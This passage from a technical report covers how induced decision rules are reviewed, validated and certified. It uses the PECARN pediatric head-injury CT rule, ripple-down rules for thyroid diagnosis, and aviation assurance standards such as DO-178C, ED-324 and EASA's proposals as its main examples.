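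Bloomfield objected that an expert can find a rule plausible even when it isn't valid. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a study in which experts were more willing to accept rules whose conditions pointed in the expected direction. If the asthma rule had exaggerated the danger of asthma, experts might have accepted it. Some problems are also too hard for experts to judge. Michie and Hayes-Michie asked thirteen chess grandmasters to comment on a computed solution to a difficult endgame by dividing it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked them not to make the comments public.

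I'd treat rejection and approval differently, and so should an assessor.

If an expert gives a reason for rejecting a rule, the developer can check that reason. An expert's approval is hard to interpret without knowing how often that expert approves false rules.

Suppose 100 rules out of 1,000 are false, and an expert approves 95% of the sound rules and 40% of the false ones. The expert approves 855 sound rules and 40 false ones, so 4.5% of the approved rules are false, compared with 10% before the review. That is a useful improvement, but 40 false rules now have an expert's endorsement.

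### A review that measures the reviewers

A better review starts with each expert working alone through a set of written cases, deciding each one and recording whether each attribute should raise or lower the risk. For pneumonia, they would record whether asthma makes it more or less dangerous to send a patient home. Reviewers should finish all the cases before they see the first rule, because seeing rules may influence their later judgments. In a pilot study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each flat's price before showing them the formula's price. People who had seen the short formula on earlier flats already gave estimates closer to its prices.

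The reviewers then read the rules and write down a cause for each one, along with the conditions under which it would stop working. A reviewer who writes only that asthma patients do better has repeated the rule, but adding that they go straight to intensive care shows that the rule will fail for patients at home. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) gives a second cause: asthmatics often seek care sooner. That benefit might continue at home, so a reviewer who thought only of this cause could approve the rule. Reviewers should therefore look for evidence outside the training file and ask what doctors or operators did between the measurements and the outcome.

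Next, the reviewers try to break each rule by describing a realistic case in which its decision would be dangerous. A program can help by listing unusual combinations of attributes that the rule covers. Ambrosino and colleagues give another sample rule that predicts low risk for patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. The project's table lists 76 or more as normal, so a reviewer could raise the case of a 22-year-old with a reading of 50.

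To measure how often reviewers miss a fault, the developer mixes in some rules known to be false. These should contain realistic mistakes, such as a shifted threshold, swapped codes or a benefit that really came from treatment. The developer also needs some rules known to be sound, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The reviewers know that the set contains false rules but not which ones. They may answer "I can't judge this", which counts as neither approval nor rejection.

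Suppose the developer adds 20 false rules to the rule base, and the reviewers catch 15 of them along with six genuine faults. If they catch genuine faults at the same rate, 75%, there were about eight and two remain. With only 20 seeded rules, however, the true miss rate could be as high as 46% at 95% confidence, which would leave about five genuine faults undetected. Even if the reviewers caught all 20, their miss rate could be as high as 14%. To show a miss rate below 5%, they would have to catch all of 59 seeded rules.

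The estimate will be too optimistic if the seeded faults are easier to find than the genuine ones. Seeding also shows whether a second reviewer helps. If two reviewers each miss five of the 20 false rules independently, only about one should get past both. If they miss the same five, the second reviewer has caught nothing the first missed, perhaps because both learned the same mistaken idea in training.

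The pneumonia project's rule sets had between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 204. If an average set were seeded with 20 false and 20 sound rules, one reviewer spending ten minutes on each rule would need about 41 hours. If that is too long, reviewers should begin with the rules that can send a patient home, because mistakes in those are the most dangerous. Before release, the developer must remove every seeded rule and check that the installed file matches the original rule base plus the approved corrections.

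## Trial in use, monitoring and changing the rules

Rules that pass testing and expert review can still fail in use, because people may ignore them, enter the wrong data or apply them to cases they were never meant for. The research network PECARN developed a rule to help doctors decide which children with head injuries need a CT scan. A scan can reveal a dangerous brain injury, but its radiation can cause cancer years later. Researchers have followed the rule from the first data to its effects on practice, and their work shows how to look for failures in use.

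### Deriving the rule with unequal error costs

Kuppermann, Holmes and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries*, studied 42,412 children who came to 25 North American emergency departments within a day of a head injury. All scored 14 or 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where 15 means fully alert. Doctors scanned 35% of them, but only 376 (0.9%) had a clinically important brain injury, defined as one that led to death, brain surgery, more than 24 hours on a breathing tube, or at least two nights in hospital.

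The pneumonia data covered only patients in hospital, but PECARN also followed up the children who had not been scanned. *When is it safe to forego a CT in kids* (Jones and Patrick, 2010) describes how the researchers checked on them using telephone calls, medical records and morgue records. Ninety-six of these children had come back for a scan, and one had an important injury.

The researchers also collected new data instead of relying on old records, which can contain information that doctors wouldn't have had in time. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), an AI agent used records from two hospitals to work on a new head injury model. The agent picked out "brain bleed" as a predictor, but doctors usually learn about a bleed only from the scan.

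PECARN derived its rule by recursive partitioning, the statistical term for growing a decision tree as ID3 does. The researchers weighted a missed injury 500 times as heavily as a false alarm, because with equal weights the best tree might have been one that recommended no scans, which would have been right for 99.1% of the children.

Suppose 1,000 children reach the same leaf and five have an important injury. The penalty is 5 × 500 = 2,500 for labelling the leaf "no scan" and 995 for "scan", so the learner labels it "scan". If only one child is injured, the penalties are 500 and 999, and the learner labels it "no scan". The two penalties are equal at one injury in 501 children, or about 0.2%.

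The result is a checklist for each age group. A child is at very low risk only if everything in the relevant column is true:

| Under 2 years | 2 years and older |
|---|---|
| Normal mental state | Normal mental state |
| No skull fracture that a doctor can feel | No signs of a fracture at the base of the skull |
| Unconscious for less than 5 seconds, or not at all | Never unconscious |
| No severe cause, such as a fall of over 3 feet | No severe cause, such as a fall of over 5 feet |
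| No scalp swelling, except on the forehead | No vomiting |
| Acting normally, according to the parents | No severe headache |

Later figures are consistent with the chosen costs. *Children With Minor Blunt Head Trauma Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Nigrovic and Kuppermann, 2019) lists the risk for children with only one of the less serious warning signs. It ranges from 1 in 411 for a small child who is not acting normally to 3 in 209 for an older child with a severe headache. All of these risks are above the break-even point, though some are based on very few injuries.

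The ratio of 500 to 1 is a human judgement that an assessor can question. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) cites a recent estimate that one in every 313 head scans given to children causes a cancer. At the break-even risk, doctors would scan 501 children to find one important injury, and those scans would cause one or two cancers. The ratio could still be right, because some cancers are curable and a missed injury can kill within hours. But the estimate supports the usual advice to consider watching a child with a single less serious sign for a few hours before deciding on a scan.

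### Validating the rule at other hospitals

Medical researchers usually test a rule in stages. They derive it from one group of patients, then try it on others at the same hospitals, and then at hospitals that had no part in deriving it. They wait until after these tests to study whether giving doctors the rule changes their decisions and their patients' outcomes.

PECARN derived its rule from 33,785 of the children and kept the other 8,627 for validation. In the validation group, the rule cleared 1,176 younger children, none of whom had an important injury, and 3,800 older ones, two of whom did. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared children who had no important injury, was 100% for the younger group (95% interval 99.7 to 100%) and 99.95% for the older one (99.81 to 99.99%).

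Those figures look better than they are because important injuries are so rare. Even clearing children by coin toss would give a value of about 99%. A fairer comparison is the number of injured children cleared among those 3,800, which was two with the rule and would have been about 37 with a coin. Sensitivity, the share of injured children the rule flags, is more informative because it doesn't depend on how rare the injuries are.

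Babl, Borland and colleagues tested the PECARN rule in Australia and New Zealand (*Accuracy of PECARN, CATCH, and CHALICE head injury decision rules in children*, 2017). Holmes, Yen and colleagues tested it on another 19,999 children at six American hospitals (*PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*, 2024).

| Validation | Age | Injured children flagged | 95% interval for sensitivity | Uninjured children cleared |
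|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospitals, 2009 | under 2 | 25 of 25 | 86.3–100% | 54% |
| Original hospitals, 2009 | 2 and over | 61 of 63 | 89.0–99.6% | 60% |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2017 | under 2 | 38 of 38 | 90.7–100% | 54% |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2017 | 2 and over | 97 of 98 | 94.4–100% | 46% |
| Six American hospitals, 2024 | under 2 | 42 of 42 | 93.1–100% | 52% |
| Six American hospitals, 2024 | 2 and over | 168 of 170 | 95.8–99.9% | 42% |

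None of the five children the rule missed needed brain surgery. Across the three studies, the rule flagged all 105 injured children under two. Its miss rate in that age group could still be as high as 2.8%, according to the confidence formula for error-free tests.

The rule was as safe at the new hospitals as at the original ones, but the last column shows that it cleared a smaller share of the older children and so could prevent fewer scans. (The 2024 figures count every enrolled child, and the total for the older group comes from NICHD, an American government health institute.) The mix of patients may have been different. According to the study's protocol, *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, the six hospitals all had specialist children's departments that treated many injuries.

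### Did scanning fall?

In the 2009 validation group, the rule would have cleared 613 of the 2,917 children whom doctors scanned, or 21%. But publishing the rule seems to have had little effect on its own on how often doctors scanned children. *Use of CT for Head Trauma* analysed a national sample of American emergency visits from 2007 to 2015. As MDedge reports, doctors scanned 33% of children with head injuries before the rule came out and 31% afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. A 2026 review, *Pediatric head injury in the emergency department*, still puts the rate at nearly 40% in some settings.

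Building the rule into hospital software may help, but the evidence is mixed. Nigrovic and Kuppermann describe a study in which scanning fell from 5.3% to 4.2% at hospitals that installed the software. (These rates are so low that they probably cover only the children at very low risk.) At two comparison hospitals without it, scanning fell from 4.1% to 2.7%. The fall at the comparison hospitals was larger, though not statistically significant, so it is hard to credit the software with the fall at the hospitals that installed it.

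*Does implementation of the PECARN rules for minor head trauma improve patient-centered outcomes* compared the periods before and after a Beirut hospital adopted the rules. The share of children given a CT scan fell from 21.6% to 18.6% overall, which could be chance. Among children under two it fell from 25.2% to 16.5%, which probably wasn't chance, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

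The benefit also depends on what doctors were already doing. Nigrovic and Kuppermann report that in Australia and New Zealand, doctors' own judgement caught about as many important injuries as the rule and raised fewer false alarms. Doctors there scanned only 10% of the children, while the rule flagged more than half of the older ones. *Predictive modeling in pediatric traumatic brain injury using machine learning* reports that one hospital in Singapore already scanned fewer than 2%. At hospitals like these, even an accurate rule would make care worse if staff treated every flag as an order to scan.

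### Running the rules silently first

In silent running, the rules process live cases and a computer stores their decisions, but nobody acts on them. The 2024 validation came close to this. Staff recorded the rule's warning signs before they saw any scan results, while doctors ordered scans as they thought best. The trial is more reliable if staff can't see the rules. Nigrovic and Kuppermann point out that the Australian and New Zealand doctors knew the published rules and had to record the signs they used, so the rules had probably influenced their judgement.

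Running the waterworks' pump alarm silently for a few months would show how often sensor readings are missing, how many alarms the operators would get each week, and where the rules' output differs from the operators' decisions. Measuring rare errors would take much longer. Only one child in 113 had an important injury, so hospitals would need to include about 34,000 children to get the 299 injuries required to show a miss rate below 1%.

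Silent running also can't show how people will react. Operators might ignore the alarm, or trust it so much that they stop checking the pumps themselves. The owner should therefore follow silent running with a period in which operators see the alarms but still make every decision, and only then consider letting the rules stop a pump.

### Bad inputs, fallbacks and counting errors

In the hospital software study, the program missed three children with important injuries, but their doctors caught them all. For two of the children, somebody had left out a warning sign or recorded it wrongly. For the third, the doctors suspected abuse, and the rule was not designed to detect injuries from abuse. So none of the three misses is clear evidence against the rule itself.

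Software can prevent some of these failures. It should treat a blank box for vomiting as unanswered instead of as "no", and clear a child only when someone has answered all six questions. It should also confirm that the child is within the operational domain: under 18, injured less than 24 hours ago, with a coma score of 14 or 15, no penetrating wound and no suspicion of abuse. Jones and Patrick worried that staff would use the rule over the telephone, where nobody can feel for a skull fracture, so the software should ask whether a doctor has examined the child.

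Cases outside a rule's domain can be common. About a quarter of the children in the Australian and New Zealand study didn't meet the rule's entry conditions. Such cases need a fallback. In a hospital, this is a doctor's own assessment, often with four to six hours of observation. For the pump alarm, it is a call to an operator, which works only if someone is on duty and can reach the pump in time.

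A case can also be within every stated limit and still be unusual. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes a system that warns an expert whenever a case differs from previous ones. Developers then don't have to write rules for situations that hardly ever occur. A new system will give many such warnings, so the owner needs enough staff to deal with them.

Once the rules are in use, the log should record the inputs, the version of the rules, the rule that applied, what people did and how the case turned out. The owner can then count errors for each rule. Suppose each of 50 rules normally makes one harmless error in 1,000 cases. A rule then has about a 2% chance of making four or more errors in its next 1,000 cases, so four is a reasonable threshold for investigation. About one of the 50 rules will still reach it by chance in each round of 1,000 cases per rule.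 Somebody should investigate every hazardous error, because these are too serious for such a threshold.

Missed cases are harder to detect than false alarms. An operator notices every false alarm, but a child whom one hospital wrongly sends home may later go to another. PECARN found such children by searching for them. A rule's owner who waits for complaints will undercount missed cases, which are the most dangerous errors.

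### Why inducing again can change distant decisions

Correcting a logged error by adding the case to the examples and running the learner again can change decisions about cases that have nothing in common with the new one. Suppose a learner has records of 101 pumps, described only by whether the bearing is hot and whether it vibrates. Every failing pump has a hot bearing and no healthy pump does, so the learned tree sounds the alarm for every hot bearing. Then two pumps with cool, vibrating bearings fail, and the developer adds them to the examples.

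| Bearing | Old records | New records | Old tree | New tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and vibrating | 40 failing | none | alarm | alarm |
| Cool and steady | 60 healthy | none | no alarm | no alarm |
| Cool and vibrating | 1 healthy | 2 failing | no alarm | alarm |
| Hot and steady | none | none | alarm | no alarm |

With the new records, testing vibration has an information gain of 0.909 bits, compared with 0.851 for temperature, so ID3 tests vibration first. Every steady bearing in the records is healthy, so the new tree classifies all steady bearings as healthy. The third row shows the change the developer wanted. The fourth shows that the alarm is now off for hot, steady bearings, which differ from the new cases in both attributes. This second change is more dangerous, because a hot bearing with a dead vibration sensor would give the same readings.

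Regression testing, which reruns the old cases, wouldn't reveal the problem because no recorded bearing was hot and steady. The developer has to compare the old and new trees directly. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so a program can compare every leaf in the old tree with every leaf in the new one and list the overlaps where the decisions differ. Two trees with 100 leaves each have at most 10,000 overlaps, which a computer can check in a moment. For a tree ensemble, the developer can use a solver to search for an input on which the two versions give different decisions.

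The developer should then count the recorded cases in each changed region. The review should start with changes from "alarm" to "no alarm", especially in regions with no cases, because an expert's judgement is the only check there.

### GARVAN-ES1 and ripple-down rules

GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests for an Australian laboratory, went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. Its experts kept correcting the rules by hand until there were about 650, and each correction risked disrupting other rules. Paul Compton and his colleague Jansen responded with ripple-down rules, a structure that limits what a correction can affect.

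In a ripple-down rule base, nobody edits an existing rule. An expert who finds a wrong decision attaches an exception to the rule that produced it. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, give an example from a reconstruction of GARVAN-ES1:

1. Patient 41 reached a rule for patients with low levels of two thyroid measurements and a high level of a third. The rule gave diagnosis 11, but the expert wanted diagnosis 15.
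2. The program displayed patient 41 beside patient 25, the stored case for which someone had written that rule.
3. The two differed in three attributes, one being that the laboratory had recorded patient 41 as sick and patient 25 as not.
4. The expert chose that difference, and the program added an exception: if the patient is sick, give diagnosis 15.

Patient 25 keeps the old diagnosis because the new condition has to exclude the stored case. The exception also can't affect patients whose cases fall under a different rule. For the pumps, the same method would keep the rule "cool, so no alarm" and add the exception "unless it vibrates", so hot, steady bearings would still trigger the alarm.

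Every rule also comes with the case that prompted it and a difference that an expert thought important. This is more than ID3 provides, though perhaps less than it seems. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* reports that experts maintaining GARVAN-ES1 never described how they reached a judgement, but gave a justification that varied with the context. The stored case also protects only patients like patient 25. If being sick is the wrong reason for diagnosis 15, the exception will misdiagnose other sick patients who reach that rule.

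### Patching or inducing afresh

Experts can patch rules quickly. Gaines and Compton report that ripple-down rules raised the rate of writing rules for GARVAN-ES1 from about two a day to ten an hour. But an expert who responds to one error at a time produces more rules than necessary. The experts' reconstruction of GARVAN-ES1 had 550 rules, while Induct, Gaines and Compton's algorithm for deriving ripple-down rules from examples, needed only 174 to fit all 9,514 cases.

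The smaller size made little difference to accuracy. In comparisons that used 8,000 of the cases to build the rules and the other 1,514 to test them, the experts' rules made about 42 errors, ID3's 41 and Induct's 35. The experts could also add a new attribute when the existing ones didn't separate two patients, which no learner can do.

Some patches can only make a rule more cautious. A seizure after a head injury greatly increases the risk of a brain injury, but the PECARN checklist doesn't include it, probably because seizures were rare in the data and usually came with a loss of consciousness. A hospital could add "no seizure" as a seventh condition. Since a child must meet every condition to be classed as very low risk, the patch can only move children out of that group, so the worst it can do is cause unnecessary scans.

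Other changes to a rule need testing on new cases. CATCH, a Canadian head injury rule, identified only 91% of the children who needed brain surgery in its validation study. Its developers proposed adding repeated vomiting as a warning sign, which raised the figure to 100%. But they chose that sign after seeing the same children's results, and Nigrovic and Kuppermann note that the revised rule needs another validation.

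Patching rules becomes impractical when conditions change too much. Gaines and Compton split ten years of thyroid cases, from late 1979 to early 1990, into eight consecutive blocks of 5,434. Rules induced from the first block were wrong on 4.3% of the second, 6.8% of the third and 14.1% of the fifth (about 770 errors). Error rates rose sharply around 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures as development of the expert system began. If Induct had derived new rules from all the data so far after every 500 cases, its error rate on the next 500 would have fallen below 2% in the later years.

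Such a change also affects the regression tests. Rules induced from the last block disagreed with 26% of the diagnoses in the second block. When a stored case fails, the developer therefore has to find out whether the new rule is wrong or the old diagnosis no longer applies.

An owner can use both methods. When someone finds a hazardous error, an expert writes an exception the same day and checks it against the stored cases. Induct could suggest an exception in under a second for the expert to accept or amend. Every year, or sooner if many exceptions accumulate, the developer induces the rules again and treats the result as a new product, with a full list of changed decisions, fresh test cases and another period of silent running. Under medical device law, the owner may also need a regulator's approval before installing the new rules.

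## Approval in aviation

An aviation authority begins by asking what would happen to the aircraft if the software gave the wrong output. The answer determines how much evidence the developer needs and, for induced rules, whether there is a route to approval.

### From failure severity to assurance level

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. They list what each function does, how it could fail and the worst effect of each failure. The severity of that effect sets the development assurance level of the software behind the function. For large aircraft the usual scheme is:

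| Worst effect | Typical meaning | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much less safety margin, or a much busier crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly less safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
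| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

The rates apply to the failure as a whole, and DO-178C does not convert them into software failure rates. Instead, the level determines how thoroughly developers must work and how much of the checking someone else must do. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives need independent verification, compared with five of the 62 at level C.

Suppose a decision tree learned from airline records detects failing bearings in an aircraft's hydraulic pumps. If the tree only suggests extra inspections to mechanics, a mistake might have a minor effect at worst. If it prompts the pilots to switch to a standby pump, a missed failure could make them lose a hydraulic system, which might count as major. If it shuts pumps down by itself and could wrongly shut down all of them, the pilots might lose control of the aircraft. The same rules could therefore be at level D,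 C or A, depending on how they are used.

The tests needed to cover an induced tree can be nearly the same at levels A, B and C. At level C the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must show that each condition can affect a decision on its own. The amount of testing therefore depends on the level for a line such as "if hot and vibrating and not newly greased". But if a tree consists of nested if-then statements with one comparison each, tests that reach every leaf satisfy all three requirements. A tree with eight leaves needs at least eight such tests at any of these levels. It is harder to meet the requirement that developers derive the tests from requirements, because an induced tree has none.

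### ED-324, a standard still in draft

In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI, which published the statement of concerns about existing standards. The committee is now writing a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Its 2025 presentation to the American regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describes the seventh draft.

The draft introduces the machine learning constituent, one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. Developers and assessors treat it as a single unit. For the hydraulic pump, the constituent would include the tree, the code that smooths the temperature signal and the code that handles a missing reading. This boundary is sensible because a bad substitute for a missing reading can make a good tree give the wrong answer.

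Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, outline the development process. (They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.) It has roughly five steps:

1. Define the constituent's requirements and structure, and check that they are correct and complete.
2. Collect and prepare the data, and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
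3. Build and train the model.
4. Verify the datasets, the data processing and the trained model against their requirements.
5. Turn the model into software or hardware under the existing standards, then check that it still performs as it did after training.

Engineers draw the process as a W because it adds a V-shaped cycle of design and checking, for the data and the model, before the usual V-shaped cycle. The last step requires care with a neural network, since the training computer and the aircraft's computer may do the arithmetic differently. For a single decision tree, the developer can compare the trained and installed versions on both sides of every threshold.

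The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stay fixed in use. Developers can't use it if the hazard assessment assigns a level above C, or above the corresponding levels for air traffic systems. The committee describes this limit as a guard against "novelty uncertainties". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

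These limits leave some cases unclear. VIPER, for instance, uses supervised learning to train a tree on actions labelled by a neural network, but that network was trained by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a later issue.

Publication of the standard has been delayed. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed ED-324 as under development. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard's status as "Draft", with a target date of 31 December and a committee meeting on 7 December. The use cases and supporting information are due in June 2027.

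Even if the standard appears on time, its first users will have to wait about six months for this supporting material. Authorities will also have to recognize the standard, as they did DO-178C, before developers can rely on it as an accepted way of meeting the rules.

### EASA's two proposals

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

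The proposal sorts systems into numbered levels by how much authority they have, separate from the lettered levels for failure severity. Level 1 AI assists a person who makes every decision. Level 2 AI can act, but a person can override it. Level 3 AI has full authority, with distant human supervision or none. A pump tree that advises the pilots would be Level 1, and one that switches pumps under their supervision would be Level 2. Either could be at assurance level C.

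NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2 and, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, only supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with knowledge-based systems to follow later. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that developers would have to define an operational domain, show that their data represents it, keep the datasets independent and monitor performance in use. Systems could not keep learning in service, so developers who re-induced the rules would have to introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

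Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 3 of its Concept Paper on AI, a non-binding document that prepares for later rules. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which EASA also calls logic- and knowledge-based AI. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, defines this type of AI as solving problems by "drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base". The examples include expert systems and inductive programming.

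*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on the Concept Paper's opening chapters, explains how EASA distinguishes knowledge-based systems from conventional rule-based software. People write every rule of conventional software into the code and can trace it. A knowledge-based system uses a reasoning engine to draw inferences from a store of rules and facts, so it may reach conclusions its designers did not foresee.

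The developer of a knowledge-based system would have to show that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative. Searching it for gaps and conflicts provides part of the evidence. EASA also treats the declared operational domain as a "proxy" for tracing. Although the developer can't link each output to a requirement, they can show that the system was working within the conditions it was built to handle.

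EASA accepts this substitute because nobody can check every behaviour of a learning or reasoning system. That is true of a large neural network, but a program can instantly check all eight leaves of the pump tree against any exact requirement. The tree therefore needs the substitute only where no exact requirement exists.

### One tree, three classifications

Suppose the developer exports the pump tree as nested if-then statements and installs it at level C to advise the pilots. Nothing in the aircraft will change the tree after that. An assessor could classify it as machine learning, knowledge-based AI or ordinary software.

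A decision tree is not exempt from ED-324 just because it is fixed before use, since ED-324 plainly covers neural networks that are fixed before use. EASA describes machine learning as "algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data". This fits the learning algorithm better than the tree it produces, which never improves in flight, but a fixed network doesn't improve in flight either.

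The installed code has no reasoning engine, which weighs against classifying it as knowledge-based AI, even though the tree is a set of explicit rules and EASA's list includes inductive programming. The code makes one comparison after another until it reaches a leaf, and cannot combine rules into a conclusion that nobody foresaw. The classification would change if the developer stored the same rules in a file and ran them through an engine such as CLIPS, the rule language behind the Manned Maneuvering Unit's fault detector. The system would then combine learned rules with a reasoning engine, which EASA calls hybrid AI.

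The rules are a problem because nobody wrote them from requirements, so the 83.5-degree threshold can be traced only to the examples. Someone who saw only the code would still take it for ordinary software, because a programmer could have written every line. A developer might also argue that the system falls outside EASA's definition of AI, which follows the EU AI Act's, because the definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs and this one only compares numbers.

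Machine learning is therefore the best classification for a tree that goes into the aircraft as the learner produced it. The evidence for each classification differs mainly in what has to justify the rules:

| | Ordinary software | Machine learning | Knowledge-based AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main guidance | DO-178C | ED-324 (draft) and NPA 2025-07 (proposal) | Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 (non-binding) |
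| Justification for 83.5 degrees | A requirement that the threshold implements | Sound data, a documented derivation and good results on separate test data | Evidence that the rule is correct |
| Evidence about the examples | None | Correct labels and coverage of the operational domain | Only what is needed to support the rules |
| Evidence about the installed program | Tests from requirements that run every statement | The same, plus a match with the trained tree | The same, plus checks of any reasoning engine |
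| Highest level | A | C in ED-324's first issue | Not settled |

A developer might prefer to call the tree ordinary software, since only that column reaches level A, but it also requires the most demanding justification for the threshold. At level D, the developer can use the method of Dmitriev and colleagues and treat the tree itself as the low-level requirements. That method no longer works at level C, where the draft machine learning standard is meant to fill the gap. At levels A and B, the developer needs real requirements for everything the tree does.

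An engineer can write requirements for an induced tree by finding a justification for each rule. If the tree sounds an alarm when a bearing reaches 83.5 degrees, the engineer might look up the bearing's safe limit and the sensor's error, then write a requirement for an alarm at 85. If the engineer does this for every rule and a programmer implements the requirements, the result is ordinary software, and the tree has served only as a guide to what the requirements should cover. Copying the 83.5-degree threshold into a requirement isn't enough, because it gives no basis for adjusting the limit for a different sensor.

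### Learned rules for a jet engine

Some rule bases don't fit into a single category. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates how many more flights a jet engine can make before it fails, using the average readings of 13 sensors during cruise. The rules are fuzzy, so a temperature can count as partly medium and partly high, and the estimate is a weighted average of the outputs of the rules that apply.

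The full tree has 411 rules. A learning procedure set the outputs of 312, and the designers fixed the other 99, including one that gives an engine no remaining life if its low-pressure section has failed. An assessor could trace those 99 outputs to design decisions, much as in ordinary software. The data still affects these rules because it determines how much wear counts as "failed".

Henry and colleagues also trained the tree in stages so that its intermediate results would keep their meaning. They fitted the lowest rules to the simulated condition of each engine component, froze them, and only then fitted the upper rules to remaining life. An engineer can therefore check the tree's estimate of the compressor's condition as well as its final prediction. Training in stages made the tree somewhat less accurate. On engines with several faults, the typical error was 8.07 flights, compared with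 6.78 when they also fitted the lowest rules to remaining life.

The tree's structure would let a solver prove, for example, that estimated remaining life never rises as estimated damage increases. Henry and colleagues did not run such a proof and do not claim certification. A proof would also not cover damage that the lower rules miss. The researchers tried all 286 combinations of three sensors, and none measured fan wear reliably. When they trained without the engines whose only fault was a worn fan and then tested on those engines, the error was 19.6 flights, compared with 10 to 13 for other kinds of fault. The estimates overstated remaining life, which is the dangerous kind of error.

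A tree like this would run on the ground, where different regulations apply. Henry and colleagues explain that airlines can get credit for engine monitoring in their maintenance programmes, but only for tasks that don't affect safety.

### The FAA's approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been working project by project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants developers to use existing processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and it settles new questions in an issue paper for each project. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes in use, and is starting with learned AI in low-risk functions.

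Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose the function partly because it was only level D, with the pilot making the decision. The company described the network and its operational domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could meet its requirements.

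How an induced tree is classified should matter less under this approach. Most of DO-178C works for a tree, so an issue paper might only have to address the missing link between the rules and the requirements. But the Collins project is a precedent only for level D. It also replaced an existing algorithm that could presumably supply the right answers, whereas the pump tree has no such algorithm.

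The FAA mainly criticises ED-324 for concentrating on how developers build a model instead of on the finished product. The FAA has told industry that it expects requirements and evidence on a model's precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence and sensitivity, and on the completeness of its data.

Sensitivity means how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. In a tree, the output stays the same until a reading crosses a threshold, when it can change from "no alarm" to "alarm". The developer could report how often readings are so close to a threshold that sensor error could push them across it. Completeness requires the data to cover every valid input. The shuttle-landing file would fail this requirement because it omits three situations, even though the finished tree gives a decision for all 256. So a developer still has to keep the examples, even though the FAA is interested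 in the finished product.

The committee's presentation partly answers the criticism by describing the draft as "performance-based", with system-level requirements for performance, data quality and process. The FAA's argument is reasonable for a small tree, because a complete check of the installed rules is better evidence than a well-run training process. But when nobody can state the right answer for every input, the assessor still needs to know where the training examples came from.

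### Objections from pilots and researchers

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's article that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aviation and that calling a system AI should not exempt it from normal standards. EASA addresses this concern by requiring explainability, which it defines as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results (quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues).

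A pilot or investigator can follow a decision tree's path from the sensor readings to the alarm, so the tree should easily meet that definition of explainability. But the path doesn't show why the threshold is 83.5. A rule could therefore satisfy the explainability requirement even if how it was derived is opaque, and assessors who want a reason for the threshold will have to ask for it separately.

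*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes the practical difficulty that EASA sets objectives without naming the tools or processes that would meet them. This is partly deliberate, because the objectives have to suit many technologies. EASA has also funded research into methods. For now, a developer has to agree with the authority on what evidence is enough. That evidence could include a count of examples in each part of the operational domain, a test of the decision tree's stability and a proof for each leaf.

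Another objection to the level C ceiling is that an authority could approve a handwritten program with eight rules at level A, but could approve an induced tree with the same eight rules only up to level C. The committee gives three reasons why machine learning needs a new standard: engineers build a model from data instead of from human knowledge, people can't directly understand a complex model, and they can't trace its detailed design to the function's purpose. The first and third reasons apply to the induced tree, but people can easily understand a tree with eight leaves.

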